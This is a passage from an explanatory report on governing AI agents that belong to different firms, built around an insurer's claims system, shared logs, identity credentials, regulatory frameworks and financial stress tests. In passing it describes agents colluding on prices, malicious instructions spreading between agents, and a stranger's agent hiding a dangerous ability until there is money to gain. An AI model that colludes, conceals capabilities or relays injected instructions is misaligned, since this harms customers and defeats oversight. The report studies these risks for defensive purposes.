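Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence. A fixed message format prevents many misunderstandings between agents, but not this one, because the repairer's agent sent a valid date in the right field. The firms have to define "finished" in their contract, then test cases where their old definitions differ.

The insurer also loses sight of most of the system as it adds partners. If it has three agents and works with ten repairers that have one each, there are 13 agents and 156 possible one-way connections. Six of these are between the insurer's own agents, and 60 are between its agents and the repairers'. The other 90 are between repairers, where the insurer can't see them. If the repairers' agents start matching each other's prices, the insurer may notice only that repairs cost more.

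To test the whole system, the firms need a shared sandbox where each runs its real agent. If the repairers refuse, the insurer can build stand-ins, but the results then depend on its guesses about how the repairers' agents work. The insurer's power to act is also limited. It can disconnect a repairer's agent but can't rewrite that agent's instructions, and once a repairer has a claim file, the insurer can't take it back without the repairer's cooperation or a court.

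### Customers' own agents

The insurer may have left the singular tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that firms can misclassify a system as singular if they built it for human customers. As soon as one customer uses an agent, the system includes an agent that the firm doesn't govern. The insurer can ask customers to declare their agents but can't force them to, and capable agents increasingly pass CAPTCHAs.

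Some of these agents can still come under shared rules. If a customer logs in, accepts the insurer's terms and connects an agent under them, the insurer knows whose agent it is and can withdraw access. Anonymous agents belong to the open tier, as do agents whose owners can't be relied on to follow the terms.

In the open tier, a firm can restrict its own agent so tightly that no stranger can make it do serious harm, or it can give the agent more freedom and rely on voluntary standards for proving agents' identities. The insurer should choose tight restrictions for now, because the infrastructure for those identity standards is immature. Its intake agent could answer anyone's general questions, but only a logged-in customer could trigger a file search or a credit.

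Test results go out of date quickly because customers' agents change whenever a supplier releases a new model, and nobody has to tell the insurer. A test also cannot prove that a stranger's agent lacks a dangerous ability, because the agent may not use it until there is money to gain.

### What a shared assessment needs

An investigator has to combine records from two firms to find out why the boiler customer got no credit. This requires several things the insurer could take for granted when it owned every agent.

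The investigator first needs to know whose agent sent the date. Technical standards for agent identity exist, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted body that issues the credentials. They compare this to the web before Let's Encrypt, a free automated service whose certificates helped make secure connections nearly universal. Credentials are also hard to cancel without a central provider, so current systems make them expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

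Without reliable identities, the number of agents is a misleading guide to how many people are behind them. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Likewise, thirty complaints to the insurer from apparently separate customers could all come from one person.

The firms then need compatible logs. In the design that Reid and colleagues describe, each firm signs the record of its own agents' actions, and a shared identity system links the records. A signature shows that the firm stands by the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the recorded event happened, so a repairer could still sign a false date. Investigators can also tag each piece of data with its origin and keep the tag as agents pass the data on, which helps them trace an error or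 a malicious instruction to its source.

Incident reports matter because a failure that spreads across firms can look trivial in each one. Ten insurers might each receive one oddly worded email and ignore it, while someone who saw all ten would recognise an attack. Public databases mostly contain failures that have already caused visible harm. Firms tend not to report failures they discover internally, partly to protect their reputations.

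Firms also need to disclose which models their agents run on. Otherwise, the insurer can't tell whether a repairer's agent is likely to have the same blind spots as its own. Model names aren't enough, though, because different models can make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The firms would learn more by running their agents on a common set of cases and comparing the mistakes.

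Finally, someone has to combine this information and be able to act on it. A marketplace can, for example, compare price changes across all its sellers and suspend agents that appear to collude. No single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted other firms' business.

### Secrecy, privacy, cost and liability

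The repairer has good reason not to show the insurer its agent's instructions, which might include the lowest price it would accept. A neutral tester could run both agents and report only the failures. Cryptographic methods can also let an agent prove that its owner has enough money for a purchase without revealing the balance. In a 2025 trial led by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data.

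That trial is encouraging, but all 13 banks lose money to fraud, so they have a reason to report it. Sellers whose agents keep prices high gain from the failure and have no reason to report it. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that the shared agreement must make monitoring compulsory in such cases.

Privacy is a more awkward problem, because a shared log can cause the leak it was meant to detect. If the insurer writes claim details into a log that every repairer can read, the log becomes a larger version of its notes folder. The insurer could replace names and policy numbers with placeholders and keep the key to itself, but other firms may still work out private facts by combining many harmless messages, or from what an agent refuses to discuss. Removing more information to prevent this makes the log less useful to an investigator.

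The cost depends heavily on how often the firms repeat the joint test. If the insurer and its ten repairers each change something once a month, and every change requires a new joint test, they would run 132 tests a year, or about one every three days. They could instead reserve joint tests for changes that affect what the firms send each other, such as a new model or a new type of message, and leave the rest to each firm's own reassessment triggers. Even so, a small repairer would pay for tests that mostly protect others, so it may need a subsidy or a contract that obliges it to take part.

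Liability is clearer towards customers than between firms. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's commentary on a global survey, describes unresolved friction between financial firms and AI suppliers over accountability, but stresses that regulators hold the financial firm responsible. The boiler customer so knows whom to complain to, but the rule doesn't settle whether the insurer can recover the money from the repairer. Their contract could settle this by naming an arbitrator, specifying which records count as evidence, and allowing time to cancel large transactions. Some harms, though, result from many reasonable actions by different agents, so no single firm is clearly to blame.

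### What the official frameworks ask for

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the firms that build on it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

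A leak caused by the insurer's three agents would be systemic for its claims department but almost certainly not under the Act. Conversely, a model that helped one person build a biological weapon could pose a systemic risk under the Act even if no agents interacted.

Developers of such models can show that they meet their binding duties under the Act by signing the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code also lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. Signatories must update their report to the EU's AI Office if their reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold, for example because a model has gained new tools. But these duties fall on the model's developer,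 who doesn't know about the insurer's notes folder or its repairers.

NIST's 2023 framework is voluntary and open to any organisation. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It covers risks from other firms' software and data, as well as monitoring and managing changes after deployment, but it has no specific procedure for testing agents from different owners together.

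Madkour, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted NIST's approach for agents in their *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2026). They pay much more attention to interaction. For example, they compare malicious instructions that pass between agents to a computer virus that changes as it spreads. Reid and colleagues draw on the profile when they advise treating every outside agent as untrusted. This advice suits the insurer's dealings with customers' agents.

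Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority released in January 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, make people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. It also recommends testing agents together as well as separately, introducing them gradually and monitoring them afterwards.

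| Framework | Agents with different owners | Changes after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Collusion as a possible source of risk, but no joint test by the firms that use the model | Developers update their reports |
| NIST | Risks from outside suppliers, in general terms | Monitoring and change management |
| Berkeley profile | Attacks and failures that spread between agents | Continuous monitoring |
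| Singapore | Division of responsibility with outside parties | Gradual introduction, then monitoring and testing |

All four cover changes after deployment better than they cover interaction between owners. An organisation can follow any of them alone, and none makes anyone responsible for combining the insurer's assessment with the repairer's.

### Stress tests in finance

Financial regulators come closest to being such a body, because they already collect information from many firms and test how those firms would cope with a shock. In January 2026, British MPs complained that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran no AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury also hadn't designated any major AI or cloud provider as a critical third party,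 a status that would put the provider under regulators' oversight. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the MPs wanted tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told them that such a test would be valuable, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026).

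In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She agreed that stress tests were useful and described work on AI scenarios for them. The Bank was also working with foreign authorities to simulate when trading agents might herd. The Treasury was still gathering evidence on critical third parties and had designated none.

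By late November, the plans were more definite. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models in its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience. In October, a group of firms and authorities simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. Regulators planned a December exercise on coordinating during several simultaneous AI-related incidents. Since July, a forum has let firms with access to advanced models share information with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre.

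However, the 2027 test concerns disruption and recovery, and the MPs had also asked about market shocks caused by AI systems. The Bank could examine those shocks in its next system-wide scenario exercise. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI was one option and that the Bank had not made a decision. In Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements are studying simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios.

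Regulators also worry about dependence on the same few suppliers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial firms, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) raises a similar concern about the euro area. In a survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These figures overlap because many firms use several suppliers. Regulators most need to know how many firms would have to stop a vital service if one supplier failed, which these figures don't measure.

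### How a system-wide test would work

A test of shared dependence could start with a hypothetical outage. Suppose 60 insurers run their agents on supplier A's model and name supplier B as their backup, but B has spare capacity for only 20 of them. Each insurer tests its plan alone and switches to B successfully. If A fails, all 60 try to switch at once, and 40 are left without a model. A regulator can discover this shortfall by collecting every firm's backup plan and asking B how many new customers it could take.

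A market test needs more than one round, because firms react to what other firms have done. Suppose ten funds use trading agents, and the regulator gives them all the same bad news. The market can absorb sales of £200 million a day, and prices fall by 1% for every £100 million beyond that.

1. Each fund runs its agent on the news in a sandbox, several times, and reports that it would sell £50 million.
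2. The regulator adds up the sales. The total is £500 million, so prices fall by 3%.
3. The regulator sends the new prices back. Six of the agents have a rule to sell another £100 million if prices fall by 2%.
4. The second wave comes to £600 million, and prices fall by another 4 percentage points.

A test of one fund would show sales of £50 million, no fall in prices and no second wave. The regulator can also use the exercise to compare remedies. If the funds spread their first sales over five days, they sell a total of £100 million a day. The market can absorb that amount, so the rule is never triggered.

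People at the funds could estimate their own reactions in a questionnaire, but they may not know what their agents would do. The funds therefore need to run the real agents, with the same model versions and instructions they use at work. Results for specific model versions go out of date quickly. The Bank's current system-wide exercise, on private markets, was still in its first round in October 2026 and is due to finish in 2027. If a test of agents took that long, the funds might replace the models before it finished. It would be better to keep the test environment running and repeat the exercise after major model releases.

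### Whether firms' own duties are enough

Existing rules already make somebody responsible, which is the best argument for relying on them. Breeden describes the Bank's rules as flexible and focused on outcomes, and says the industry supports this approach. New joint guidance on cyber risk, open for consultation until February 2027, clarifies existing requirements without adding any. Firms also know their own systems much better than a regulator does, and they might take less care if a central body appeared to be checking the system as a whole.

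Current levels of autonomy also support this position. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank and the FCA in which 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. The survey also found that 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These categories overlap. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far.

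But the same committee warns that agents could amplify market swings even if each one works as intended, so the system could fail even if every firm met its duties. Nagaraj and Lee's result on shared models supports this, since no firm can measure on its own how closely its errors match other firms' errors. Firms may even profit from the failure. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models and had no explicit way to communicate. A petrol station's duty to manage risks to itself gives it no reason to look for this effect.

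*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless somebody enforces common rules. In its thought experiment, 100 fishing boats receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with all the fish, so fewer boats may turn back next time. A real market may instead punish carelessness, for example if customers leave an insurer that leaks their files. The argument applies best where customers can't see the harm or where other people bear it.

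In finance, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Bank defends its existing rules, but it is also building simulations and tests of the whole system. It could learn a good deal about shared models from these before it needs new powers over firms. Other sectors often have no equivalent of the Bank to run such exercises. The insurer has a financial regulator, but the boiler repairer and the makers of customers' assistants generally don't, so a stress test of the financial sector could leave out most of the agents the insurer deals with.
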